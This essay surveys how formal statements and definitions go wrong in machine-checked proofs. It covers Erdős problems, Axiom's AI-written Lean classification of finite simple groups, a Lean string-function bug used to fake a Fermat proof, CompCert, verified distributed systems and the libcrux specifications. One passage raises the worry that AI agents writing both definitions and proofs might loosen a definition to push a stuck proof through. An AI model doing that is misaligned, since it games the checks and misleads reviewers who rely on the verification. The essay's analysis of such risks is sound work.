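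DeepMind's formal statement of the conjecture contained an unintended extra hypothesis, which made the statement weaker. According to *Formal Conjectures*, Aristotle's proof did not use the hypothesis, so the error did not affect the result. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* reports that Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who ran Aristotle, believed the formal statement was faithful to a strengthened form of the conjecture on the Erdős problems website.

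The more important omission was in Erdős's own papers. He stated the problem in three of them and left out a key hypothesis in two. Terence Tao pointed out that without this hypothesis, the problem follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. By this criterion, if an increasing sequence of whole numbers starts at 1, and each later term is at most one more than the sum of the terms before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of distinct terms. Nobody had noticed the connection until Aristotle found a proof within hours. The proof was correct for the problem as the website stated it, but it did not settle the harder version that includes the hypothesis.

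*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* calls this case a misformalization that went undetected until an AI found a trivial proof. That description seems misleading, because a perfect translation of the website's text would have been just as easy to prove. To catch the error, a reader had to compare the Lean statement with Erdős's papers, not just with the informal version beside it.

The same audit mentions other Erdős problems in which AI systems exposed ordinary translation errors. The formal statement of problem 56 lacked a hypothesis, and that of problem 480 required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0.

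### What the counts imply for Mathlib

These audits examined statements that use Mathlib, not a sample of its definitions. In most of the cases above, the library's definition was sound, but whoever wrote the statement had misunderstood or misapplied it. Finding 14 unfaithful statements in 100 therefore doesn't mean that about 14% of Mathlib's definitions are wrong.

Mathlib probably has fewer such errors, because many proofs rely on its central definitions, while a problem in a collection often has no proof and nothing built on it. But the manifolds with fractal boundaries show that those proofs don't always expose a mistake.

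Human review is a weaker reason for confidence. The 14 errors got through even though a reviewer who knows Lean and the relevant mathematics must also approve every contribution to Formal Conjectures, and experts, including several Mathlib maintainers, audited the first set of problems before its release.

The counts are also hard to convert into an error rate per definition, because one definition can affect many statements. The single mistake in NTP4VC's array swap produced five false targets. A mistake in a basic Mathlib definition could affect far more, so even a low error rate per definition might matter a good deal.

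Some of the collections' definitions end up in Mathlib. Formal Conjectures has 251 files of definitions and lemmas that its authors needed and Mathlib lacked. Its contributors are gradually moving them into the library. Each new definition is supposed to come with small theorems that test it. The collection had 2,144 of these tests in its latest count, and 98% had proofs.

The risk of error also depends on the kind of mathematics. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test of language models on conjectures about integer sequences, argues that its statements carry a fairly low risk because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations. Statements that rest on long chains of Mathlib definitions carry more risk. Most entries in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* are school and undergraduate problems, where its programs could look for bad subtractions and divisions. The missing Hausdorff condition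 involved no arithmetic, so a program that checks denominators would have missed it.

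## The classification of finite simple groups in an AI-written library

The Poincaré statement was wrong because it lacked one condition. The classification of finite simple groups offers many more chances for such a mistake, because its statement lists groups, and somebody has to define each one. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a complete Lean proof of the classification. The definitions in its statement come from an AI-written library.

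### The theorem and its list

A group is a collection of transformations in which any two, carried out one after the other, make a third, and each has an inverse. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives the example of the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. According to the classification, every finite simple group is one of these:

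- **A cyclic group of prime order**, such as the five rotations of a regular pentagon.
- **An alternating group on at least five symbols**, which consists of the rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce.
- **A group of Lie type.** There are sixteen infinite families of these, built over number systems with finitely many elements.
- **A sporadic group.** There are 26, and they fit into none of the families. The largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

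The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work exposed mistakes in the published arguments. Most were small, such as errors in tables or dropped hypotheses, but 34 deviations from the published record were more serious.

*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), on the project's website, states the theorem in one sentence. In the Xena post that contains the false Fermat's Last Theorem, Kevin Buzzard reports how much code the Lean version of that sentence needs. The file with the statement imports over 900 files from the Tau Ceti library, more than 250,000 lines in all. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine the statement's meaning.

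At 50 lines to a page, 5,600 lines would fill about 110 pages, which a specialist could read. But Buzzard wrote on 12 November that he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions of the sporadic groups, most of which are not in Mathlib.

### Who wrote the definitions

The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative are incubating an experimental library called Tau Ceti. Humans write and review "roadmaps" that set out which mathematics the library should contain. AI systems write all the Lean code for the mathematics, and other AI systems review it, following human-written instructions to look for misformalizations and vacuous statements. Humans can report problems but are asked to leave the repairs to the AIs.

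According to the project's description, AI-written definitions are "a priori, untrustworthy" but are expected to gain trust as people and programs prove more theorems with them and connect them to other parts of mathematics. Damiano Testa, who works on Mathlib, is also wary of such definitions. In *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2*, a talk in Beijing, Testa (2026) says they tend to be more prone to misformalization than human-written ones because AI agents are less aware of context.

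Humans had already tried to write the statement. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) gives a Lean version with four alternatives joined by "or" and an axiom in place of the proof. In the forum thread *The state of finite simple groups*, Wu (2024) asked how far the Lean community had got. Buzzard thought getting humans to formalize such a long proof would be hopeless, and that AI might soon do a decent job. Johan Commelin wanted to update the 2019 statement, and said that even if AI did the proofs, "we still want to do the statement by hand."

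Van Doorn's version defined most of the sporadic groups by presentations. A presentation consists of a few elements that generate the group and some equations they satisfy. For example, two elements a and b with a⁴ = 1, b³ = 1 and (ab)² = 1 generate the rotations of the cube, where a is a quarter turn about a face and b is a third of a turn about a corner. Presentations are short, but a small slip can change the group completely. If somebody types a⁵ instead of a⁴, the group has 60 elements instead of 24, and with a⁶ it is infinite. This isn't obvious from the equations. Buzzard remarked in Wu's thread that defining the sporadic groups should be easy, but that proving anything about the definitions should be much harder.

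### What the successful proof rules out

Buzzard nevertheless thinks there is good reason to believe the statement is correct. He writes that by far the strongest evidence is that Axiom's code proves it.

The argument works because the list is in the theorem's conclusion. If Tau Ceti had left out M₁₁, a sporadic group with 7,920 elements, then M₁₁ would be a finite simple group not on the list, so the formal statement would be false and nobody could prove it. The same would happen if the library defined M₁₁ wrongly, because the real M₁₁ would match nothing on the list.

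This can catch subtle omissions. One of the Lie-type families starts with a group that isn't simple, although half of its elements form a simple group, the Tits group. A definition that used only the family's general formula would leave out the Tits group, and the proof would be impossible to complete.

Groups that appear on the list twice are an exception. The alternating group on eight symbols has the same structure as PSL₄(2), a group of Lie type. If a library defined PSL₄(2) wrongly, the theorem would still be true because the alternating group would still be on the list.

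A list that includes extra groups also passes. The groups PSLₙ(q) are simple except when n = 2 and q is 2 or 3. If the definition omitted these exceptions, the list would include two groups that aren't simple, one with 6 elements and one with 12. The proof would still work, because every finite simple group would still be on the list.

Mathematicians were once in a comparable position with the Monster. Bernd Fischer and Robert Griess predicted it in 1973, but Griess did not construct it until 1980. In the meantime, anyone who listed the Monster risked including a group that did not exist, but its inclusion could not make the claim "every finite simple group is on this list" false.

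Mathematicians often use the classification to prove that no finite simple group has some property, by checking the entries one at a time. An extra entry gives them more to check, but it can't make their result false.

A counting argument also rules out most extra entries among the sporadic groups. Suppose that each of the library's 26 sporadic entries is one specific group. There are 26 real sporadic groups, which all differ from one another and from every group in the infinite families. Axiom's theorem applies to all of them, so each must match something on the library's list. Unless one of the library's infinite families contains a sporadic group by mistake, the 26 real groups fill all 26 sporadic entries, leaving none that could be wrong. At worst, some labels are swapped. If the name "Monster" were attached to the definition of the Baby Monster, the classification would still be correct,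 but a later theorem that used the name would be about the wrong group.

Counting doesn't help with the infinite families, because an infinite family can contain every group it should and also groups it shouldn't. The worst mistake would be a definition so broad that every finite group satisfies it. Suppose a library counted a group as "of Lie type" if it had the same structure as some group of invertible matrices over a finite number system. Every finite group can be represented as a group of rearrangements of n objects, and each rearrangement can be written as an n × n matrix of zeros and ones, so every finite group would meet this condition and the classification could be proved in a few lines.

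The length of Axiom's proof is only weak evidence against such a mistake, because the agents started from a blueprint based on the published proof and had little reason to look for a shortcut. The structure of the published proof is better evidence. It assumes that some finite simple group is missing from the list and takes the smallest such group, so every smaller simple group inside it is on the list. It then uses detailed facts about those smaller groups. If "of Lie type" meant nothing, knowing that a group was of Lie type would provide no such facts, and the proof could not continue. But this helps only if the whole proof uses Tau Ceti's definitions. If the agents used stricter definitions of their own and converted to Tau Ceti's at the end, they might never notice that Tau Ceti's were too loose.

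An easy test would be to prove in Lean that some small group, such as the cyclic group with four elements, is *not* on the list. Such a proof would be impossible under the degenerate definition.

So Buzzard's evidence is strong for the sporadic groups, whose definitions he worried about, and weaker for the families of Lie type. It also depends on nobody having loosened a definition to get a stuck proof through, which is a real concern when AI systems write both the definitions and the proofs.

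### Theorems about the groups on the list

In Wu's thread, Commelin pointed out that the 2019 statement covered only the hard half of the classification. The other half is that the groups on the list are simple, and Commelin thought proving this would make a good warm-up. Wu added that somebody should also prove the groups finite, which is far from obvious if they are defined by presentations.

A separate Lean project has proved much of this other half for its own definitions. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, constructs groups on the list and proves that each is simple and how many elements it has. By September the project covered the cyclic and alternating groups, 6 of the 16 Lie-type families and 15 of the 26 sporadic groups, but not the other 11, which include the Monster. For the PSLₙ(q) family, the theorem states exactly which cases are not simple,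 so the groups with 6 and 12 elements could not be included by mistake.

Counting a finite simple group's elements is a nearly conclusive check on its definition. Höhn notes that, by the classification, the number of elements determines a finite simple group, apart from certain pairs. So if there is a Lean proof that the library's "Monster" is simple and has the right number of elements, it is the Monster, however strange the definition looks. The count would also expose any swapped labels.

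One exceptional pair is the alternating group on eight symbols and PSL₃(4), which both have 20,160 elements. The others come from the Lie-type families B and C, whose groups Bᵣ(q) and Cᵣ(q) have the same number of elements but different structures when r is at least 3 and q is odd. Höhn tells these apart by counting the kinds of elements that are their own inverses. For example, B₃(q) has three such kinds and C₃(q) has two. The Lean code proves that the B and C groups differ, but the corresponding count for the pair with 20,160 elements has not yet been done.

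Some would go further and define a group by its number of elements. Mario Carneiro once asked on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site, how to state the classification, and got suggestions like "the group which is simple and has order <big number>". He called these technically true but not helpful. A reader could not learn from such a definition of the Monster how to construct the group, or whether it exists.

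It is unclear whether Tau Ceti contains theorems like Höhn's for all the groups in its statement. Its description doesn't mention any, and if it had them all, Buzzard would have had less reason to call the classification proof the strongest evidence. Höhn's results are about different definitions, so applying them to Tau Ceti would first require a proof in Lean that, for example, Höhn's M₂₄ has the same structure as Tau Ceti's. That proof would itself be a useful check, since two projects are unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

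### Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is even longer relative to its statement. Anthropic's Lean proof, which Hales says it announced on 4 September, is 13 million lines long, but the statement needs only whole numbers, powers and inequality. According to Buzzard, any mathematician who knows Lean could spot the mistake in his two-line false version.

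A reader could understand what the theorem meant without compiling the project, but checking the rest was harder. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code, and his computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He told the company that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The Riemann hypothesis is in between. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof written with Claude. The formal statement takes two lines, but a reader must also trust the library's definition of the zeta function, which is much more complicated than the definition of a power.

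Here the successful proof is only weak evidence that the definition is right, because ζ appears in a hypothesis, "if ζ(s) = 0". The proof would have failed if the definition had given ζ an extra zero in the wrong place, but missing zeros would only have made the theorem easier to prove.

Much of it comes from Mathlib. The statement was in Mathlib before Alpöge's proof, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described it in a journal, along with a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes that uses the same theory. So nobody could have adapted the statement to suit Alpöge's proof. Mathlib also proves that its ζ equals the usual infinite sum when the real part of s is above 1, and that ζ is differentiable everywhere except at s = 1. By a standard result in complex analysis, only one function has both properties away from s = 1, so a reader who accepts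 this doesn't have to follow how Mathlib constructs ζ.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof. It noted that experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement. Members of these communities also put the statement in a file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.

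Andrew Sutherland ran many of the checks at MIT. He reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the 8,322 Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies. This rules out the possibility that somebody changed the definition of ζ but left the two lines of the statement as they were, which a reader of the statement would miss.

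*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that a reader who wants to know what Alpöge proved needs only two of the proof's 175,187 files. One of them contains four further statements, including the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to ζ. Unlike the main statement, these were not already in Mathlib under a name that experts had vetted, so somebody had to read them. They are short and build on Mathlib's definitions, so reading them is a much smaller job than reading 5,600 lines about finite groups.

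### The Hodge conjecture

The proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, which needs 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, has neither of these advantages, because its definitions are new and there is no proof to test them.

The conjecture concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations over the complex numbers. Each smaller shape of this kind inside a larger one has a "class", which records algebraically how it sits there. A function called the cycle class map assigns these classes. According to the conjecture, every class of a certain type is a combination, with rational coefficients, of the classes of smaller shapes. Buzzard gives the cycle class map as an example of what Mathlib lacks.

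If a mistake in this map produced too many classes, the formal conjecture would be easier than the real one, and if it produced too few, the formal conjecture could be false. Proving the formal version would rule out only the second mistake. The classification was also easier to check because mathematicians already knew all the groups that should be on the list and could count them, whereas nobody has such a list for the Hodge conjecture.

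The 10,000 lines are not strictly comparable with Tau Ceti's 5,600, because Buzzard counted only the lines with relevant definitions in Tau Ceti. Still, anyone who reviews the statement for Formal Conjectures, the collection its author has submitted it to, will have a lot to read.

### Lean code for a different theorem

In all these cases, the formal statement is at least meant to be the theorem in question, which is not always true of Lean code published with a paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code and says that for around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. Some of the code proves only intermediate results, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published the collection before all the formalizations were finished.

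One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960, in all dimensions and characteristics. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which is weaker than the paper's headline result, though Buzzard calls it "already an impressive achievement".

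## Definitions that describe running code and hardware

The definitions in the classification of finite simple groups describe abstract objects, so a reader can compare them only with what mathematicians mean by the words. Proofs about software also need definitions of things that already exist and run, such as a programming language, a processor, a network or a library function. Engineers call such a definition a model, and it is wrong if the real thing behaves differently.

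A model usually appears in a theorem as a hypothesis: if the processor behaves as the model describes, then the program meets its specification. If the model leaves out something the processor does, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to the actual processor. But people can look for such errors by running the processor and comparing its behavior with the model.

### A string function with two meanings

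Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Strings*, a logical model specifies how strings of text behave in terms of arrays of bytes. Compiled programs use a different representation, with a stored length and optimized operations. Proofs normally use the model, so if the optimized operations disagree with it, a theorem about a program can be false of the program that runs.

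The logical definition and the compiled code differed for `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a low-level function that cuts a slice out of a string. Given a request for a one-byte slice at an extremely large position, far beyond the end of the string, the logical definition returns the empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire original string. Trail of Bits found the problem while testing a new way of reviewing code with OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

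No string is that long, so either answer would have done as a placeholder value. A single convention for a meaningless request is harmless, as with 1/0 = 0. Two conventions for the same function are a contradiction waiting for somebody to combine them, and Lean has a feature that makes this possible. A proof can evaluate an expression in the ordinary way, from its logical definition, or it can use `native_decide`, which compiles the expression, runs it and accepts the answer. Compiled code is much faster, so this is useful for long calculations. The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used both:

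1. Let s be the text "a truly marvelous proof", and let t be the one-byte slice of s at the huge position.
2. Ordinary evaluation proves that t is empty.
3. Native evaluation "proves" that t equals s.
4. So s is empty, although it plainly contains text. From this contradiction Lean can prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The kernel worked correctly here. Lean adds the result of step 3 as an axiom, and the kernel accepts axioms without proof. The command `#print axioms` therefore lists `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1` alongside Lean's three standard axioms, and anyone who follows the usual advice on validating a proof would notice it. By contrast, the two kernel bugs that Lean's developers fixed in the same release made the kernel accept something it should have rejected.

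Lean users already knew that `native_decide` carried this risk in general. In *Using `native_decide` to prove False?*, Rute (May 2025) asked the forum for ways to derive a contradiction with it beyond the three he knew. Robin Arnez replied that one could define a compiler bug as something that lets you do this under otherwise sound conditions.

The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The compiled function could read memory that the program had already released, and it also returned the wrong string. The developer hargoniX proposed a fix for the memory error about 90 minutes after Trail of Bits reported it, and the team merged the fix roughly three hours after the report. Five days after the report, Rob23oba removed the disagreement between the function's model and its compiled version. Both fixes are in the stable release of 14 September, and the Lean Language Reference's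 *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes the second as repairing a "model/runtime mismatch". They had already appeared in the release candidate, which the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc1* (2026) dates to 10 August.

A mathematician can avoid the problem by not using `native_decide`, but that doesn't help someone who proves a theorem about a Lean program and then compiles the program. Suppose a program shows users one-byte slices of a secret string, and its author proves that it never reveals more than one byte at a time. The proof needs only the logical definition, so `#print axioms` lists no unusual axioms. But under Lean 4.33.1, a user who could choose the slice's position might have received the entire secret by choosing an enormous one.

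### Processors in CompCert's theorem

CompCert is a compiler for the C programming language, written mostly in Rocq. Its main theorem is that if CompCert successfully compiles a program, and the program does nothing that the C standard leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, then the assembly code behaves as the source does. The theorem depends on formal definitions of C and of the assembly language of each processor that CompCert supports.

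Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined everything that CompCert's correctness theorem relies on without proof. They also covered CompCert-KVX, a version with extra optimizations and support for the Kalray KVX processor. They found no errors in the verified parts but several in the definitions.

One wrong definition concerned the KVX's speculative load instruction. An ordinary load from an invalid memory address stops the program, but a speculative load returns 0. The assembly model defined it this way, following the processor's documentation. However, the processor and CompCert have different rules for which addresses are invalid. The processor divides memory into pages and allows access to all of any page that belongs to the program. CompCert's memory model consists of separate blocks, and an address just past the end of a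 block is invalid even if it is on the same page. At such an address, the model returned 0 while the processor returned whatever was stored there.

An optimization that relied on the 0 would have produced incorrect code despite having a correct proof. The repaired model returns "undefined", a value that can stand for any other, so a proof can no longer assume anything about the result.

Another group of errors concerned registers, the few storage places inside a processor. CompCert's assembly language includes pseudo-instructions, such as "copy this block of memory", which unverified code later expands into several real instructions. The expansion may need extra registers for intermediate results, so the pseudo-instruction's definition has to list every register that the expansion overwrites. The compiler then knows not to keep anything important there. Some of these lists were incomplete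 for ARM, AArch64 and RISC-V processors.

Monniaux and Boulmé think that none of these omissions could have produced incorrect code, because CompCert never kept lasting values in the registers concerned. But this was lucky, because some pseudo-instructions overwrote the register that holds the return address, where execution continues after a function finishes. Many compilers save this address only in functions that call other functions, since nothing else should change it. CompCert does this only on PowerPC, and only in part. If it had done the same on AArch64 or RISC-V, all the proofs would still have succeeded, but some functions would have returned to the wrong place.

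CompCert also models memory as infinite. In C, a program requests memory by calling `malloc`, and careful programmers check whether the request failed. In the model it never fails, so an optimization that deleted these checks would be provably correct. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no optimization in CompCert that deletes them. A research version, CompCertS, removes the assumption of infinite memory, but this required a large extension of the compiler.

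### Which language is C?

Errors can also occur at the source end of CompCert's theorem. Monniaux and Boulmé give a short program with a global array `t` of three characters. A function in the program declares a second array `t`, of four characters, and on the same line an array `s` of size `sizeof(t)`. By the C standard, `t` now means the new array, so `s` should have four characters, but CompCert gave it three. The mistake was in the unverified step that turns the program's text into the formal object that the theorem is about, so the theorem held, but for a slightly different program from the one written.

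An error in the treatment of bitfields made CompCert's definition of C too narrow. A bitfield is a group of bits inside a larger unit of memory called a word. If a program writes to one bitfield in an uninitialized word and then reads that bitfield back, it should get the value it wrote. In CompCert's model, the result was "undefined", because the model did not track the bits separately. CompCert's theorem then guarantees little about a program that depends on this value, although the program is valid C. Running such a program in CompCert's reference interpreter exposes the problem, because the interpreter stops and reports undefined behaviour. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no part of the compiler that turns the error into incorrect code.

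Because of doubts of this kind, the team behind seL4, an operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof in Isabelle, chose not to use CompCert. Gernot Heiser, seL4's lead designer, explained that his team couldn't be certain that CompCert and their own proofs relied on the same assumptions about C. If two projects define C differently, a correct proof about the source code and a correct proof about the compiler don't combine into a proof about the compiled program. The seL4 team instead compiles with the ordinary compiler gcc and checks the resulting binary against its own model of C.

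### How people found CompCert's errors

Most of the bugs that Monniaux and Boulmé describe were in the last stage of the compiler, which expands pseudo-instructions and prints the assembly code as text. CompCert-KVX, for instance, printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which inverts every bit of the result. The compiler uses "nand" only for an uncommon pattern in the source code, so nobody noticed until the developers compiled randomly generated programs. CompCert itself printed some multiply-and-add instructions with their arguments in the wrong order. These instructions are also rare, because the compiler uses them only when the programmer explicitly requests them in the source code.

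Sometimes another tool exposed the error. A mistake in the memory-copying code for AArch64 produced impossible instructions, which the assembler rejected. On four processor families, the memory-copying code overlooked cases where two operands share a register. This mistake was worse because the assembler accepted the incorrect program. For the speculative load and the incomplete lists of registers, Monniaux and Boulmé identify the code changes that fixed the errors, but not how the errors were found. Random programs would have had trouble exposing either error, because both were harmless until somebody wrote an optimization that relied on them.

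By then, researchers had already spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert with random C programs, according to *Formally verified compilation*, a page from AbsInt, the company that sells the compiler. As of early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which they could not find errors that produced wrong code. They had earlier found some bugs in it, but again only in the unverified parts and the specifications.

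Monniaux and Boulmé also looked at axioms, which worry many users of proof assistants. A Rocq program can call outside code written in OCaml, which the programmer declares with an axiom. If the programmer means to declare a natural number n below 10 but types "n < 0", the axiom makes everything provable, because no such number exists. A simple precaution is to prove that at least one suitable value exists, as 0 does for "n < 10".

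But an axiom can be consistent and still be false of the code. In Monniaux and Boulmé's example, a function always returns at least 3 according to its axiom, but the OCaml code returns 0. Rocq can then prove that a test returns true, while the compiled program returns false. This is the same kind of disagreement as in Lean's string function. A subtler example is an OCaml function that returns the number of times it has been called. In Rocq, f(x) = f(x) is always true, but two successive calls to this function return different numbers.

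These examples show what could go wrong, but Monniaux and Boulmé traced no actual CompCert bug to an axiom about outside code. CompCert mostly avoids the danger by using outside functions only for suggestions, such as which register should hold a variable, and not assuming that the suggestions are right. Researchers work hard to eliminate axioms about outside code, but Monniaux and Boulmé suggest that testing the printer and the instruction definitions might do more for reliability.

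### Networks that repeat themselves

A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, so a proof about one needs a model of the network and often of the disk. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified research prototypes. IronFleet and Verdi keep identical copies of a service on several servers, and Chapar stores data under named keys. The search turned up 16 bugs:

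| System | Specification | Interface code | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Verdi | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The interface code, which Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, is unverified and connects the verified program to the network and the disk. The proofs assume it behaves in certain ways, and in all eleven cases it behaved differently. One can treat either the code or the assumption as wrong, just as one could repair Lean's string function on either side.

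Chapar is supposed to guarantee causal consistency, which means that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. Its algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose packets or deliver them twice. Fonseca and colleagues constructed a case in which client A stores "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another key. The network then delivers the packet containing "NA" again, and a server changes "Request" back to "NA". Client C reads "Reply" but finds "NA" under the first key.

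Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency is guaranteed if the communication properties stated in their model hold. This is correct, but a theorem with an overly narrow model typically fails because the running system doesn't satisfy the model's assumptions. The developers suggested several repairs, such as replacing UDP or including reordered packets in the model.

Verdi's developers assumed that one system call would read a client's entire request, so the server crashed when the network delivered a request in parts. They also assumed that the disk writes each log entry completely or not at all. If a server crashed halfway through writing an entry, it would crash again every time it tried to recover.

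Another Verdi bug occurred in a function that Rocq had generated from verified code. The function calls itself once for each log entry that a lagging server has missed, and on a real computer each call uses some of a limited area of memory called the stack. When a server returned after missing more than 500,000 requests, the leading server ran out of stack and crashed. The function was correct, but Rocq's logic does not represent running out of memory. The proof's model of a computer therefore had unlimited memory, as CompCert's model of `malloc` does.

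### Specifications that allow too much

Fonseca and colleagues' two specification bugs did not make the existing systems misbehave. They would have allowed incorrect systems to pass.

IronFleet's servers detect repeated requests and carry them out only once. Without this check, a client that resends a request after receiving no answer could make the same bank transfer twice. However, the specification did not require the check. Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines of code, and the modified system still passed verification. They also combined the specification with that of a simple counter included with IronFleet, and proved that a single "add one" request could leave the counter at any value.

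IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but didn't consider it a bug. They said they had known about it, and that linearizability, the property they had set out to prove, does not as they understand it require each request to be carried out exactly once. In response to the report, they added a comment to the source code. Fonseca and colleagues still counted the gap as a bug, because application programmers generally expect this guarantee. Since the two groups understood the term differently, other users might well do so too.

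Chapar's specification bug was a simple mistake in a test program. The program simulates a user who uploads a photo and then posts a message about it. Another user who sees the message should be able to see the photo. The program was supposed to check that the photo was not empty, but it checked the message instead. This check could never fail because the program had already confirmed that the message read "Uploaded".

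The three bugs in the tools are not wrong definitions, but two of them together let IronFleet's tools mark any program as verified, including one that asserted a falsehood. IronFleet's distribution included incompatible library files, which made the prover crash on startup. Another program read only the first line of the report, which mentioned no errors, and missed the message about the crash.

Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the verified protocols themselves, which are hard to get right. For comparison, they sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs, and 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. They also studied only three verified prototypes, although the pattern is the same as in CompCert.

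### The libcrux dispute

Both of those specifications were too permissive. A specification can also be false of correct code. Such an error ought to be easy to notice, because the proof should fail. In 2026, researchers reported two such errors in libcrux, a cryptographic library by the company Cryspen.

Cryspen's programmers write libcrux in Rust. A tool called hax translates the code into F*, a verification language, in which they prove that it matches a mathematical specification. *Verification Theatre* (2026), by Nadim Kobeissi of the firm Symbolic Software, describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, and three of these were wrong specifications.

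Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) explains two of them in detail. Both concern ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3328 and compresses them to d bits to save space. To decompress a number y, a computer multiplies it by 3329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Computers usually round down when they divide whole numbers, so programmers first add half the divisor, here 2ᵈ⁻¹. The specification instead added 1664, which is half of 3329, rounded down. That is the right number for compression, where the divisor is 3329, and somebody had apparently used it for both.

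| Bits (d) | Compressed number (y) | Specification's result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 832 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2496 | 1665 |
| 4 | 1 | 312 | 208 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The specification is wrong, but Symbolic Software slightly overstates the error by claiming that the results differ for every input at every bit length ML-KEM uses. This is true for 1, 4, 5 and 10 bits. For 11 bits, the two formulas agree on 0 and differ on only 5 inputs in 16.

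The other error was in the specification of encryption. ML-KEM stores polynomials in two forms, an ordinary one and a transformed one that makes multiplication faster. The specification added a polynomial in the transformed form to others in the ordinary form without converting it back, which is like adding a distance in miles to one in kilometres. The conversion was present in a similar formula two lines earlier and in the specification of decryption.

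The Rust code was correct in both places, so the errors in the specification did not affect libcrux users. The proof that the code matched the specification would have failed if F* had checked it, but Cryspen's build files told F* to accept the module's proofs without checking them. According to Symbolic Software, the project's documentation nevertheless listed the module as fully verified. Both errors dated from the first version of the specification, in August 2024.

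Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) reports the third wrong specification, in the code for ML-DSA, a digital signature standard. This code uses AVX2, a set of instructions that let Intel processors handle several numbers at once. The proofs do not cover the processor itself, so they rely on axioms about what each instruction does. An incorrect specification of multiplication made these axioms false. This is potentially more serious than the ML-KEM errors, because every proof that uses a false axiom assumes something untrue, which makes those proofs easier to complete.

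Cryspen's main public reply, *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), appeared on 12 February, before these details were out. It responded to Symbolic Software's earlier findings. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, wrote that the guarantees covered only the verified modules, that libcrux was still a pre-release, and that nobody had so far found a bug in its verified code. Symbolic Software published the ML-KEM errors in answer to that last claim. The errors were in the specification and the running code was right, so whether they refute the claim depends on what counts as verified code.

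Bhargavan also wrote that every change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it. This is hard to reconcile with a build that skips some proofs by default. He acknowledged that in nine years of work on HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use, the team had twice found errors in the high-level specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs.

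### A shared model of Rust

An error in hax could affect every project that uses it, whereas a wrong formula for decompression affects one algorithm, because hax determines what Rust code means in F*. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) examines hax's translation from Rust to F* with small programs written to expose its weaknesses.

One weakness of the F* model is how it handles addition. If a sum is too large for its type, a Rust program compiled in debug mode stops with an error. In release mode, which developers use for finished software, the result silently wraps around, so 255 + 1 is 0 in an eight-bit type. The F* model always follows debug mode. A theorem may therefore guarantee that a function either returns the right answer or stops, while the released program can return a wrong answer and keep running. Symbolic Software calls this a conditional gap because it does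 harm only if a caller lets the numbers leave the required range.

A model can also specify too little. ChaCha20, a widely used cipher, repeatedly rotates the bits of 32-bit numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. The F* library specifies only that rotation takes two numbers and returns a third. F* accepted a correct version of the cipher, but it would also have accepted a weak one that rotated by 15, 11, 7 and 6 places.

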